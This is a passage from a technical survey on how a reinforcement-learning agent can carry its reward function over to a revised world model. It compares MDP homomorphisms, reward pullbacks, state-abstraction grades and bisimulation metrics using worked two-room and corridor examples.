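Comparing goals requires more than this, because a policy ordering ranks bad policies as well as the best ones. In *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023) state the stronger result that every policy of the image has the same values as its lifted version. They also extend the theory to continuous states and actions, where the first condition compares the probability of each measurable set of image states with the probability of the set of detailed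 states that map into it. Lifting is harder there because an agent can't divide a probability equally among infinitely many actions, but they prove that a lifted policy still exists if the action spaces are locally compact metric spaces, which covers the usual subsets of Euclidean space.

### Pulling a reward back

In an ontological crisis, the detailed model is the new one, and it has no rewards yet. The agent therefore can't check the second condition, but can use it as a definition. The pullback of an old reward R̄ along h is

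(R̄∘h)(s, a, s') = R̄(f(s), gₛ(a), f(s'))

In the split two-room world, pulling back the reward for being in x gives 1 in x₁, 1 in x₂ and 0 in y. The map must still meet the first condition, and the new starting distribution must match the old one when summed over each group of new states that map to the same old state. We call the map exact if both requirements hold.

If two reward functions rank policies the same way in the old model, their translations along an exact map rank policies the same way in the new one. To prove this, we start with any policy in the new model, including one that treats x₁ and x₂ differently, and its occupancy measure, the discounted count of how often it makes each transition. We add up the entries for all the new state-action pairs that map to the same old pair. By the first condition, the totals satisfy the old model's flow equation: the visits to a state equal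 the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it. An old policy that chooses actions in proportion to these totals therefore has them as its occupancy measure. For any R̄, it earns the same under R̄ as the new policy earns under R̄∘h.

For example, suppose the agent starts in x₁, always switches out of x₁ and y, and stays in x₂ once it gets there. Of its 10 discounted steps, it spends 1.68 in x₁, 1.51 in y and 6.81 in x₂. In the old model, this corresponds to 8.49 steps in x, with a switch on 1.68 of them, or 19.8%. An old policy that leaves x with probability 0.198 and always leaves y earns 8.49 from the reward for x, and the new policy earns the same amount from the pullback.

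The old counterpart of a new policy depends on the map and the transitions but not on the reward. If two old rewards rank all old policies the same way, that includes the counterparts, so their pullbacks rank all new policies the same way. Conversely, if two old rewards rank a pair of old policies differently, their pullbacks rank the lifted versions of those policies differently.

We can check this result against the three changes to a reward that preserve its policy ordering. Shaping an old reward with a potential Φ and then pulling it back gives the same reward as pulling it back first and then shaping with Φ(f(s)). Multiplying by a positive number before or after the pullback also gives the same reward. S'-redistribution keeps the average reward over old next states fixed, and the first condition makes this equal to the average of the pulled-back reward over new next states, so the pulled-back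 change is also an S'-redistribution.

*Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines a class of homomorphisms as linear maps between the occupancy measures of two MDPs, rather than as maps between their states and actions.

### Which distances survive the translation

A distance between two old goals should not change merely because the agent now describes the same situation in more detail. Whether a STARC distance passes this test depends on how it measures size. Skalse and colleagues show that max J − min J, the range of returns that policies can earn, is a valid norm for canonicalised rewards. Write W(R) for this range, and use it both to normalise and to measure. Canonicalising a reward shifts the returns of all policies by the same amount and so leaves W unchanged. For two rewards that are not indifferent between all policies, the distance is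 then

d(R₁, R₂) = W(R₁/W(R₁) − R₂/W(R₂))

An exact map doesn't change this number. Every new policy has an old counterpart with the same return, and every old policy lifts to a new one with the same return, so a reward and its pullback have the same range of returns. This also holds for the combined reward inside the outer W, because the pullback of a difference is the difference of the pullbacks.

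The unweighted L2 version fails the test. The table compares the two distances between the reward for being in x and the reward for every switch when x or y splits into several rooms that behave as x₁ and x₂ do above. The agent starts in x, and the L2 column uses STARC's VAL canonicalisation with a policy that picks actions at random.

| Model | Distance by range of returns | Distance by unweighted L2 |
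|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| x split into two | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| x split into nine | 1.53 | 1.90 |
| y split into two | 1.53 | 1.15 |

The canonical forms of these two goals have opposite signs for both actions in x and the same signs for both actions in y. L2 adds one term for each entry, so each extra copy of a state gives that state more weight. With enough copies of x, the two goals would look completely opposed, and with enough copies of y, they would look almost identical. The constant factors that relate one STARC distance to another therefore depend on the model.

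*Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* (2025) notes that the composition of two homomorphisms is also a homomorphism. An agent that refines its model twice using exact maps therefore ends up with the same reward whether it translates in two steps or in one.

### No exact map for the corridor

The corridor shows how easily an exact map can fail to exist. Suppose that the new corridor has the reward de Blanc's intuition favours, 1 in E and 0 elsewhere. The optimal values are then:

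| Distance from the right end | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old corridor | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 | – |
| New corridor | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 6.561 |

A homomorphism preserves optimal values, so A would have to map to an old cell worth 6.561. No old cell is worth that.

Changing the reward in the new corridor would not help, because the transitions alone rule out an exact map. One action in A leaves the agent where it is, so A must map to an old cell with such an action, which means 1 or 4. If A maps to 1, then B must map to 2, because the other action in 1 leads to 2. By the same reasoning, C must map to 3, and D and E to 4. But both actions in E lead to cells that map to 4, while one of the actions in 4 leads to 3, which is a contradiction. Mapping A to 4 fails by the same argument with the old cells in reverse order.

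An agent can thus lose every exact map by discovering one extra cell. Ravindran and Barto, in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, say that the conditions are very strict and often leave only trivial images. They give the example of a building where an agent must fetch an object from each of five similar rooms. The building as a whole has no useful image, so they apply the conditions only inside the rooms. The agent can then learn one fetching routine and use it five times, but this doesn't provide a reward for the whole building.

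Other researchers have loosened the conditions. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) introduces a relation between a model and its abstraction that every homomorphism satisfies, and shows that it can also hold where no homomorphism exists. Majeed and Hutter go further and merge state-action pairs whenever their values are close, even if the actions lead to different places. In their grid example, they reverse the effects of "up" and "down" in one cell and adjust the rewards to compensate. The cell's transitions and rewards no longer resemble those of its mirror image, but its action values still do, so the two can share one abstract state. But to use this method, the agent would have to know the action values in the new model, which depend on the reward it is trying to find.

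Ravindran's procedure for finding homomorphisms has a similar gap. It groups the detailed model's state-action pairs by reward, then splits the groups until the first condition holds. In an ontological crisis, the detailed model has no rewards to group by, so the agent would have to look for maps that preserve transitions alone, or transitions and something else it can observe.

### Approximate maps

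If no exact map exists, the agent could settle for one that is nearly exact. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, let states share an image even if their rewards and transitions differ, and give the image a weighted average of them. They bound the cost of using such a map. If an agent finds the best policy for the image and lifts it, its value at any state falls short of the optimum by at most

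(2/(1 − γ)) × (K_r + (γ/(1 − γ)) × δ × K_p/2)

K_r is the largest gap between a detailed reward and the corresponding image reward. K_p is the largest total gap in transition probabilities for any one state and action, where the total is the sum over the groups the agent might land in. δ is the difference between the largest and smallest rewards in the image.

In the corridor, the map that lines up the right ends sends E to 4, D to 3, C to 2, and both A and B to 1. It fails to preserve transitions for only one move, because stepping right from A leads to B, which maps to 1, while stepping right from 1 leads to 2. If B gets all the weight in the average, the image is exactly the old corridor. The pullback makes K_r zero, δ is 1, and K_p is 2 because all the probability for that move goes to the wrong state. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 180.

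No policy in this corridor can earn more than 10, so a guarantee of losing at most 180 is uninformative. The actual loss is zero, because "always step right" is optimal in both corridors. Ravindran and Barto note that an approximate homomorphism exists from any MDP to any other, usually with a bound too loose to be useful, and that an approximate map can still yield an optimal policy. For a pulled-back reward, the bound is informative only if K_p is below (1 − γ)/γ, which is 0.11 here. A map between deterministic models meets this condition only if it has no errors, since one misplaced move makes K_p equal to 2.

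The bound also concerns only how well the agent pursues the reward it has been given. An approximate map can go wrong earlier, by turning two versions of the same old goal into different new goals. Take the old corridor's reward and shape it with a potential of 10 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere. Stepping left from 1 now earns −1, stepping right from 1 earns −10, and stepping left from 2 earns 9. The other rewards stay the same. Pull both rewards back along the map that lines up the right ends, and compare two policies for an agent that starts at the left end:

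| Policy | Old corridor, original reward | Old corridor, shaped reward | New corridor, original reward | New corridor, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep stepping left | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Keep stepping right | 7.29 | −2.71 | 6.56 | −12.44 |

In the old corridor, both rewards favour walking right by 7.29. In the new one, the original reward still favours walking right, but the shaped reward favours staying at the left wall. The shaped reward includes a penalty of 10 for leaving cell 1, which the agent incurs once in the old corridor. In the new corridor, A and B both map to cell 1, so the agent incurs the penalty twice on its way out.

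Making the rewards depend on the next state as well would remove this particular error, since shaping then pulls back to shaping under any map, but it would introduce another. The step from A to B would take its reward from the old transition "step right from 1 and arrive in 1". Because that transition never happens in the old corridor, its reward could be any number, say 5, without affecting the agent's old preferences. But in the new corridor, an agent with that reward would do best to pace between A and B for ever. An agent with an approximate map therefore needs to know which of many equivalent reward functions to translate, and it can't work this out from its old preferences.

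### When the new model is coarser

A pullback needs a map from new states to old ones. But if the agent discovers that two of its old states were the same state, the natural map goes from old states to new ones. Suppose it believed x₁ and x₂ were separate rooms, with rewards of 1 and 0, and then learns that they are a single room x with two doors. Both x₁ and x₂ map to x, and there is no reason to choose one old reward over the other as the reward of x.

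If x₁ and x₂ had the same reward, the agent could keep that reward for x. The homomorphism's second condition requires the two rewards to be equal when the map runs from old states to new ones. If they differ, the agent needs a rule for combining them, such as an average, and has to decide how much weight to give each. Using a function from new states to old ones would mean treating x as either x₁ or x₂.

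Many new models are finer than the old one in some respects and coarser in others. A quantum model, for example, includes distinctions that a classical one lacks but omits others, such as the exact position and speed of each atom. The agent may then have no suitable map from either model to the other.

### What is left for minimal change to decide

Suppose that the agent does have a map h from new states to old ones. It can then use any distance for a single state space to compare its old reward R̄ with a candidate new reward R, by measuring the distance between R̄∘h and R, which are both rewards on the new states. Every pseudometric gives zero between a reward and itself, so whichever distance the agent uses, R̄∘h changes its values least, tied with the rewards that express the same preferences. Minimising the distance therefore only recovers the translation that the map had already made.

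The distance is useful if the pullback is not among the candidates. An engineer might be able to implement only rewards of a simple form, or might want to know how far someone else's proposal departs from the old goal. The engineer can then use the distance to rank the candidates, but the ranking reflects how close they are to the map's translation of that goal.

In the corridor, several maps have an equal claim. Each of the following fails at exactly one of the ten moves. The last two reverse the corridor and exchange left and right, as the action maps allow:

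| New cells that map to 4 | Other cells | Move that fails | Translated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | D to 3, C to 2, A and B to 1 | right from A | be in E |
| D and E | C to 3, B to 2, A to 1 | left from E | be in D or E |
| A | B to 3, C to 2, D and E to 1 | left from E | be in A |
| A and B | C to 3, D to 2, E to 1 | right from A | be in A or B |

K_p is 2 for all four maps, so the loss bound can't distinguish them. The distance between rewards can't either, because each translated goal is at distance zero from the old one under its own map. The translated goals still differ from one another, and for an agent that starts in A, the first two are 0.53 apart by range of returns. An agent that knows which way is left can reject the last two maps, but that knowledge doesn't come from the transitions. To prefer the first map to the second, the agent has to decide whether standing one cell short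 of the wall counts as being at the end.

Soni and Singh (2006) face the same choice of maps in *Using Homomorphisms to Transfer Options across Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains*, where they apply a policy that an agent learned in a small MDP to a larger one. One of their domains is Keepaway, a simulated football exercise in which a team tries to keep the ball from its opponents. When the team gains a player, either of two teammates in the new game could correspond to the single teammate in the old one, and each choice gives a different map. Soni and Singh supply the candidate maps by hand, and the agent learns which to use in each situation from the reward it earns in the new game. An agent in an ontological crisis can't choose a map this way, because it would need the reward that it is still trying to choose.

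## State abstractions: comparing rewards on a shared coarser model

When neither of two models maps onto the other, both may still map onto a third, simpler one. Suppose an agent believes that x is two rooms and y is one, then learns that x is one room and y is three. In both models, "stay" leaves the agent where it is, and "switch" takes it to a random room of the other kind. There is no exact map between these models in either direction. But if the agent ignores which x-room or y-room it is in, both models reduce to the original two-room world. The agent can then compare its old reward with a candidate new one in that world, using any distance between rewards on a single state space.

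Each of these groupings is a state abstraction, and its blocks are the states of the coarser model. In this example both groupings are exact maps, so a reward that is constant within each block keeps its policy ordering. Swapping x and y leaves the coarse model's transitions unchanged, so the agent has to decide that the old x-block and the new x-block are the same room.

### Five grades of abstraction

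How many states an agent can group together depends on what the grouping must preserve. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorted the existing criteria for grouping states into five grades, which *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates. Several of the criteria use action values. The value of an action in a state is the expected discounted reward from taking it once and then following a given policy. Its optimal value is the expected discounted reward if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

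| Grade | What all states in a block must share | Is the coarse model's best policy optimal in the detailed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Each action's reward and its probability of leading to each block | Yes |
| Policy values | Each action's value under every policy | Yes |
| Optimal action values | Each action's optimal value | Yes |
| Best action and value | The best action and its value | Yes |
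| Best action | The best action | Not always |

The grades run from finest to coarsest, so any grouping that meets one row's condition also meets the conditions in the rows below it. A grade only limits which states an agent may merge, so a grouping that merges nothing satisfies all five. The model grade is close to an MDP homomorphism. Congeduti and Oliehoek note in *A Cross-Field Review of State Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* that the two coincide once the grouping covers actions as well as states.

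In the second row, "every policy" has to mean every policy that acts the same way throughout a block. Otherwise, the order of the grades does not hold. For example, when x splits into x₁ and x₂, the two rooms behave identically, but a policy that stays in x₁ and leaves x₂ gives them different values.

Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* gives an example in which three of the grades require different state variables. Each state of its grid world has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. An agent needs both positions and the colour to preserve the optimal action values, because the colour affects the reward for one of the actions. It needs only the two positions to preserve the best action and its value, and only the horizontal position to preserve the best action alone. However, an agent that plans using only the horizontal position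 arrives at a suboptimal policy.

### The grade decides which goals are the same

No two cells of the old corridor have the same optimal value, so the first four grades merge no cells. The same is true of the new corridor with a reward of 1 in E. One corridor therefore still has four states and the other five, so there is no shared model in which to compare the rewards.

The best-action grade merges all the cells of each corridor, because stepping right is best in every one. Each corridor becomes a single state that both actions lead back to. The two corridors now match, but so do many different goals, since any reward that increases from left to right makes "right" the best action everywhere. Such rewards can still rank the other policies differently. Suppose one reward gives 1 in E, and another adds a penalty of 10 for each step spent in A. Starting in A, one policy leaves at once and paces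 between B and C for ever. Another tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to leave A, then walks to E. The second policy scores higher without the penalty (5.96 against 0) but lower with it (−12.22 against −10).

The single state also needs its own reward. If the agent averages the old corridor's rewards over its four cells, both actions get 0.25, so the coarse model gives the agent no reason to step right. This is how the best-action grade can lose the best policy. The result also depends on how the agent wrote its goal as a reward. Potential shaping can turn a reward of 1 for being in cell 4 into a reward of 0.9 for each step that ends there. Both rewards express the same preferences in the old corridor. But the shaped reward averages 0.45 for stepping right and 0 for stepping left, so in the one-state model stepping right is better under the shaped reward, while the two actions are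 equally good under the original.

### The blocks depend on the reward

An agent whose reward is zero everywhere can merge all its states under every grade. Any two models then have a common coarser model, but only because the agent has no preferences to compare. One reward may require distinctions that another does not. For example, the agent can merge the two rooms even under the model grade if the reward is 1 in both x₁ and x₂, but not if it is 1 in x₁ alone.

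The same difficulty arises in transfer learning, where an agent reuses what it has learned on one task for another. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that a grouping of states suits another task only if that task preserves the same equivalences. Walsh and colleagues cautiously keep every state feature that matters to at least one task the agent has already solved.

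Two rewards thus need blocks fine enough for both, and separating the states that either reward separates isn't always enough. Suppose there are two doors, and a coin toss decides which of two rooms lies behind each. The first door leads to a warm, lit room or a cold, dark one. The second leads to a warm, dark room or a cold, lit one. An agent that cares only about warmth can treat the doors as the same, and so can an agent that cares only about light. But a model that tracks both has to separate the doors, because the first provides both warmth and light or neither, while the second always provides exactly one.

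In an ontological crisis, the agent doesn't yet have the second reward. Each candidate may require different blocks, so the agent would measure the old reward's distance from each candidate in a different coarse model. If a candidate distinguishes x₁ from x₂, blocks fine enough for it must separate them, even though the old reward doesn't. The agent can then either use a pullback to assign old-reward values to x₁ and x₂ separately, or keep the coarser blocks and average the candidate within them.

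### Averaging within a block

A block's averaged reward for an action is a weighted sum of its states' rewards for that action. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) require only that the weights in each block be nonnegative and add up to 1.

This leaves a great deal open. Suppose that the old reward is 1 in x and 0 in y, and that a candidate new reward is +1 in x₁, −1 in x₂ and 0 in y. The table gives the candidate's distance from the old reward in the two-room model, by range of returns:

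| Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Averaged reward in x | Distance from the old reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Depending on the weights, the candidate can express exactly the old preferences, no preferences at all, or the reverse of the old ones.

With equal weights, which Abel and colleagues use in their experiments, the result depends on how finely the new model divides the world. If the agent discovers that x₂ is two rooms, each with a reward of −1, the average in x falls from 0 to −⅓, and the distance rises from 1 to 2.

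Averaging can also hide a new concern completely. Suppose the new reward adds 1 to the old one in x₁ and subtracts 1 in x₂, so that x₁ is worth 2 and x₂ is worth 0. With equal weights, the average in x is still 1, so the distance from the old reward in the coarser model is zero. Yet an agent in x₂, which should stay there under the old reward, should now leave and keep switching until it reaches x₁. If the agent is equally likely to start in x₁ or x₂, the distance between the two rewards in the more detailed model is 0.96, almost as large as the distance between the old reward and complete indifference.

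Weighting each room by how often the agent is there would make the weights depend on its policy. An agent that settles in x₁ or x₂ would give that room nearly all the weight. Congeduti and Oliehoek explain that fixed weights are a problem even for ordinary planning, because they ignore the information an agent's past movements carry about which state in a block it is in. The coarse model can therefore differ completely from the process it is supposed to represent, and its best policy may be useless.

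They describe an alternative that avoids choosing weights. A bounded-parameter MDP records the lowest and highest reward and transition probabilities for each block, so the agent can plan for the best or the worst case. For the reward of 2 in x₁ and 0 in x₂, this gives an interval from 0 to 2 in x, while the old reward gives just 1, so the new concern is at least visible. But the distance from the old reward is 0 if the agent uses the top of the interval and 1 if it uses the bottom. To get a single number, the agent must again make a choice that the two models don't determine.

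### Merging states that are nearly alike

Two states in a realistic model are seldom exactly alike, so Abel and colleagues let an agent merge states that differ by up to some ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent merges states only when every action's optimal values are within ε of each other, then following the coarse model's best policy costs at most

2ε/(1 − γ)²

from any starting state. They prove this in three steps. First, averaging changes each action's value by at most ε/(1 − γ). Second, an action that looks best in the coarse model is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than the true best action, since its value may be too high by ε/(1 − γ) and the true best action's too low by the same amount. Third, the agent may make an error of this size at every step, and the discounted total of these errors is at most 1/(1 − γ) times larger.

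They prove a looser bound for merging states with similar rewards and transition probabilities:

2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³

where |S| is the number of detailed states. Either bound is meaningless once it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the most that any policy can earn. With γ = 0.9, the first is informative only if ε is below 0.05. In a five-state model, the second requires ε to be below about 0.0011.

To reduce the new corridor to four blocks, the agent has to merge at least one pair of cells. The closest pair is A and B. If E has a reward of 1, stepping left is worth the same in both, but stepping right is worth 6.56 in A and 7.29 in B. Merging them requires ε to be at least 0.729, which gives a bound of 146 in a corridor where no policy can earn more than 10.

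The bounds can be much too pessimistic, and some simple environments contain states that are exactly alike in the respects that matter. One of Abel and colleagues' test environments is a grid of 10 rows and 4 columns in which the agent earns a reward only at the top. Merging each row reduces the 40 states to 10 without lowering the policy's value. In another, where a taxi has to deliver passengers, the coarse model's policy kept its full value up to an ε of about 0.025, then deteriorated sharply because the agent could no longer complete the deliveries. In an environment with 100 states and random transitions, no two states had the same action values, and performance declined gradually as ε grew.

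In *Pseudometrics for State Aggregation in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Ortner points out another drawback of "nearly alike": one state may be close to a second, and the second to a third, without the first being close to the third. The agent can then merge the middle state with either neighbour. This happens in the new corridor with ε = 0.85, where B is close enough to merge with A or with C, but A and C are too far apart. Both choices leave four blocks. Merging A with B can reproduce the old corridor's transitions, but merging B with C cannot, because only B can step left out of the block and only C can step right.

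*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* describes a way around this. The agent divides the range of action values into intervals of fixed width and merges states whose values fall in the same interval for every action. This makes the blocks unique, but two states with almost equal values may be separated if an interval boundary lies between them.

Like the bound for approximate homomorphisms, these results cover only a reward the agent already has. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* constructs groupings with guarantees for a distribution of tasks. To use such a grouping in an ontological crisis, the agent would need a distribution over the goals it might adopt.

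### Linearly related values

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, drop the requirement that the states in a block be alike. Each abstract state u stands for a probability distribution ν over detailed states, and one detailed state can belong to several abstract ones. They require that drawing a detailed state from u's distribution and moving once in the detailed model give the same probabilities for the next detailed state as moving once from u in the abstract model and then drawing a detailed state.

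If this holds for every detailed policy, the value of u under a policy is the ν-weighted average of the detailed states' values. If the starting distribution is also a mixture of the distributions ν, every policy has the same expected return in both models, and optimal policies correspond. The first condition holds whenever every row of the detailed model's transition probabilities is a linear combination of the distributions ν.

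None of this involves rewards, so one compressed model works for any pair of them. It also shows when fixed weights are justified. Suppose that in the split two-room world, staying in x₁ or x₂ moves the agent to x₁ or x₂ with equal probability, as does switching out of y. Whenever the agent enters or stays in x, it is then equally likely to be in either room, whatever its policy. Equal weights are therefore correct if it is also equally likely to start in either. A reward of +1 in x₁ and −1 in x₂ then gives every policy an expected total of zero, so adding it to the old reward doesn't change the agent's preferences.

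The linear condition from Zhao and colleagues allows some reductions that an MDP homomorphism doesn't. In their example, every action leads to one of two distributions over next states or to a mixture of them. Two abstract states are enough, whereas they argue that a homomorphism needs at least three. But the condition isn't strictly weaker than that for a homomorphism, as they describe it. The original split world, where staying in x₁ keeps the agent in x₁, is a counterexample. A homomorphism merges x₁ and x₂, leaving two states, but the linear condition needs three because it has to reproduce every detailed policy, including one that stays in x₁ and leaves x₂.

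Where the condition fails, Zhao and colleagues use the closest linear fit and bound the difference in a policy's return by the error in its expected next-step values, divided by 1 − γ. They report that their method trains more efficiently than older aggregation methods and produces policies of competitive quality in environments including a four-room navigation task and queueing networks.

The method is less suited to comparing goals across models. An abstract state's reward averages over what the detailed policy does in each of its detailed states, so it changes with the policy and isn't a reward function on the abstract model. Two agents with different detailed models would therefore have to match their policies before they could compare their rewards. The method also doesn't give the two corridors a common model. An agent can reach every cell and choose which way to go from it, so an exact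 compression needs as many abstract states as cells, which is four for the old corridor and five for the new one.

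## Bisimulation metrics between the states of two models

No exact map connects the two corridors, and no useful grouping gives them a common coarser model. In their exact forms, both methods treat two states as either the same or different, so one extra cell rules out a match. A bisimulation metric instead gives every pair of states a distance, which is small if the two behave almost alike. An agent could then match each new state with the nearest old one and use these matches to translate its goal.

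### Bisimilar states

Bisimulation comes from computer science, where David Park and Robin Milner developed it around 1980 as a test of whether two processes behave alike. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou extended it to processes that involve chance, and Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig extended it to MDPs. In an MDP, a bisimulation relation sorts the states into blocks so that any two states s and u in the same block satisfy two conditions for every action a:

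R(s, a) = R(u, a)

P(C | s, a) = P(C | u, a) for every block C

Here P(C | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s into block C. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relation puts them in the same block. In the split two-room world, x₁ and x₂ are bisimilar as long as they have the same reward. The conditions for a bisimulation relation are the same as those for the model grade of state abstraction.

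Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, describe the usual way to find the blocks. We start with all the states in one block, split it by reward, and then keep splitting any block whose states differ in their probabilities of reaching some block. The table shows what happens if we do this for both corridors at once, with a reward of 1 in cell 4 and in E:

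| Round | Blocks |
|---|---|
| 1 | {4, E}, {1, 2, 3, A, B, C, D} |
| 2 | {4, E}, {3, D}, {1, 2, A, B, C} |
| 3 | {4, E}, {3, D}, {2, C}, {1, A, B} |
| 4 | {4, E}, {3, D}, {2, C}, {1, B}, {A} |
| 5 | {4, E}, {3, D}, {2, C}, {1}, {B}, {A} |
| 8 | Every cell is in a block of its own |

After three rounds, the corridors match except that cell 1 has two counterparts, A and B. In round 4, A separates from 1 and B because stepping right from A doesn't lead to 2 or C. In round 5, 1 and B separate because stepping left from 1 leads back to 1, while stepping left from B leads to A. The difference then spreads one cell to the right in each round until it separates the two right ends, so no old cell is bisimilar to any new one.

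Tiny numerical differences can also prevent two states from being bisimilar. A version of an example from Ferns and colleagues has four states and one action. States u and v lead only to themselves. State s leads to u with probability p and otherwise to v, and state t does the same with probability q. If no state has a reward, all four are bisimilar. If v has a positive reward, however small, s and t are bisimilar only if p and q are exactly equal. The probabilities in a model usually come from measurements or estimates, so two states will seldom be bisimilar even if they are the same for all practical purposes.

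### From a relation to a distance

Ferns and colleagues require a distance that is 0 exactly when two states are bisimilar and that varies smoothly with the rewards and probabilities. Setting the distance to 1 for all states that aren't bisimilar would not be smooth, because a tiny change in a reward or probability can stop two states from being bisimilar and make their distance jump from 0 to 1.

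The bisimulation metric compares rewards by their absolute difference, and probability distributions over next states by the transport distance, also known as the Wasserstein or Kantorovich distance. The 2005 sequel, *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012), explains this distance with a pile of sand and a hole of the same volume. One distribution gives the amount of sand at each place, and the other gives the amount that each place in the hole can take. If we add up the distance that each unit of sand travels into the hole, the transport distance is the smallest possible total.

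Suppose that an action leads from one state to x with probability 0.7 and to y with probability 0.3. From another state, the same action leads to x with probability 0.4 and to y with probability 0.6. Turning the first distribution into the second with the least movement means shifting 0.3 of the probability from x to y. If x and y are 10 apart, the distance between the distributions is 0.3 × 10 = 3. If x and y are only 0.1 apart, it is 0.03. Total variation, a simpler measure equal to half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is 0.3 in both cases because it doesn't depend on how similar x and y are.

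In general, a plan λ says how much sand λ(i, j) to move from each state i to each state j. The amounts leaving i must add up to P(i), and the amounts arriving at j must add up to Q(j). The transport distance is then

W(P, Q; d) = the minimum over plans λ of the sum of λ(i, j) × d(i, j)

The bisimulation metric combines this with the difference in rewards:

d(s, u) = max over a of { |R(s, a) − R(u, a)| + γ W(P(· | s, a), P(· | u, a); d) }

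This equation has d on both sides, since the cost of moving sand between two states is itself the distance between them. We can solve it by setting all distances to zero and applying the formula repeatedly. The first application gives the largest difference in immediate rewards, the second adds the differences one step ahead, and so on. Because γ is below 1, later steps add less and less, and the distances converge to a unique solution, called a fixed point. Ferns and colleagues prove that two states are at distance zero if and only if they are bisimilar.

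The four-state example no longer changes abruptly. If v has a reward of 0.01 and γ is 0.9, u and v are 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 apart. With p = 0.50 and q = 0.51, the optimal transport plan moves 0.01 units of probability between u and v, so s and t are only 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0009 apart.

In their first paper, Ferns and colleagues weight the difference in rewards by 1 − γ, which keeps all distances between 0 and 1 when the rewards are in that range. The sequel drops this weight, and so do the calculations below. With γ = 0.9, the unweighted distances are ten times as large as the weighted ones.

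### Comparing states in different models

The original metric compares states within one MDP. The older way to apply it to two models is to put their states into a single MDP, called the disjoint union, with no transitions between the models. The metric then gives a distance between any state in one model and any state in the other.

Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define the distance directly between a state s of one model and a state s' of the other:

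d(s, s') = max over a of { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s', a)| + γ W(P₁(· | s, a), P₂(· | s', a); d) }

The models may have different states, but they must have the same actions and discount factor. The transport plan moves probability from old states to new ones. Tao and colleagues object to the disjoint union because it makes the total variation distance between an old distribution and a new one always 1, however similar the models are, and this prevents useful simplifications. Their version also requires fewer distances. For the corridors, it needs distances only for the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of an old cell and a new one, while the disjoint union has 9 × 9 = 81 pairs of cells.

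They prove that the distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality across three models:

d(s₁, s₃) ≤ d(s₁, s₂) + d(s₂, s₃)

for any states s₁, s₂ and s₃ of the first, second and third models. The proof joins two transport plans, so that sand goes from the first model to the second and then on to the third. The joined plan may not be the cheapest way from the first model to the third, but the cheapest can't cost more. For individual states, the metric therefore meets the requirement that several small revisions should not add up to an unbounded change.

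The new definition gives the same distances between old and new states as the disjoint union. Each state leads only to states in its own model, so both methods solve the same equations for these pairs. Symmetry and the triangle inequality therefore also follow from the original metric, if we put all three models into one disjoint union. Tao and colleagues mainly add tighter bounds and a calculation that takes less compute.

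### The distances between the two corridors

With a reward of 1 in cell 4 of the old corridor and in E of the new one, the distances are:

| Old cell | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 3.45 | 4.26 | 5.16 | 6.16 |
| 2 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.11 | 4.74 | 5.74 |
| 3 | 5.55 | 5.16 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 5.26 |
| 4 | 6.55 | 6.16 | 5.74 | 5.26 | 2.52 |
| Nearest old cell | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

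If we match each new cell with its nearest old cell, we get the map that lines up the right ends. It is one of the four approximate maps we found earlier, and it translates the old goal into being in E.

Cell 4 and E are 2.52 apart, although an agent that stays in either earns 10. The distance is so large because the formula takes the maximum over actions at every step, so it measures the mismatch along the worst possible sequence of actions, taken in both corridors.

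Suppose two people start at the two right ends and both take four steps to the left. One ends up in cell 1, after bumping into the wall once, and the other in A. Then both take three steps to the right. The first is back in cell 4 and gets a reward of 1, while the second is only in D and gets none. From then on, they alternate one step left with one step right, so their rewards differ by 1 at every second step. The total discounted difference is 0.9⁷/(1 − 0.81) = 2.52, and no other sequence of steps gives a larger one.

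In the two-room example, x and y are 10 apart, the largest possible distance. If the agent always stays, it earns 10 in x and nothing in y. An optimal agent would switch out of y at once, so the optimal values of x and y are 10 and 9. The metric compares the rewards that the same actions earn from each state, even if an optimal agent would not take those actions.

Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, proves that the metric is the value of a game whose positions are pairs of states. One player chooses actions to maximize the total difference in rewards, while an opponent chooses the transport plan to minimize it. In the corridors, each action leads to a single cell, so the opponent has only one possible plan.

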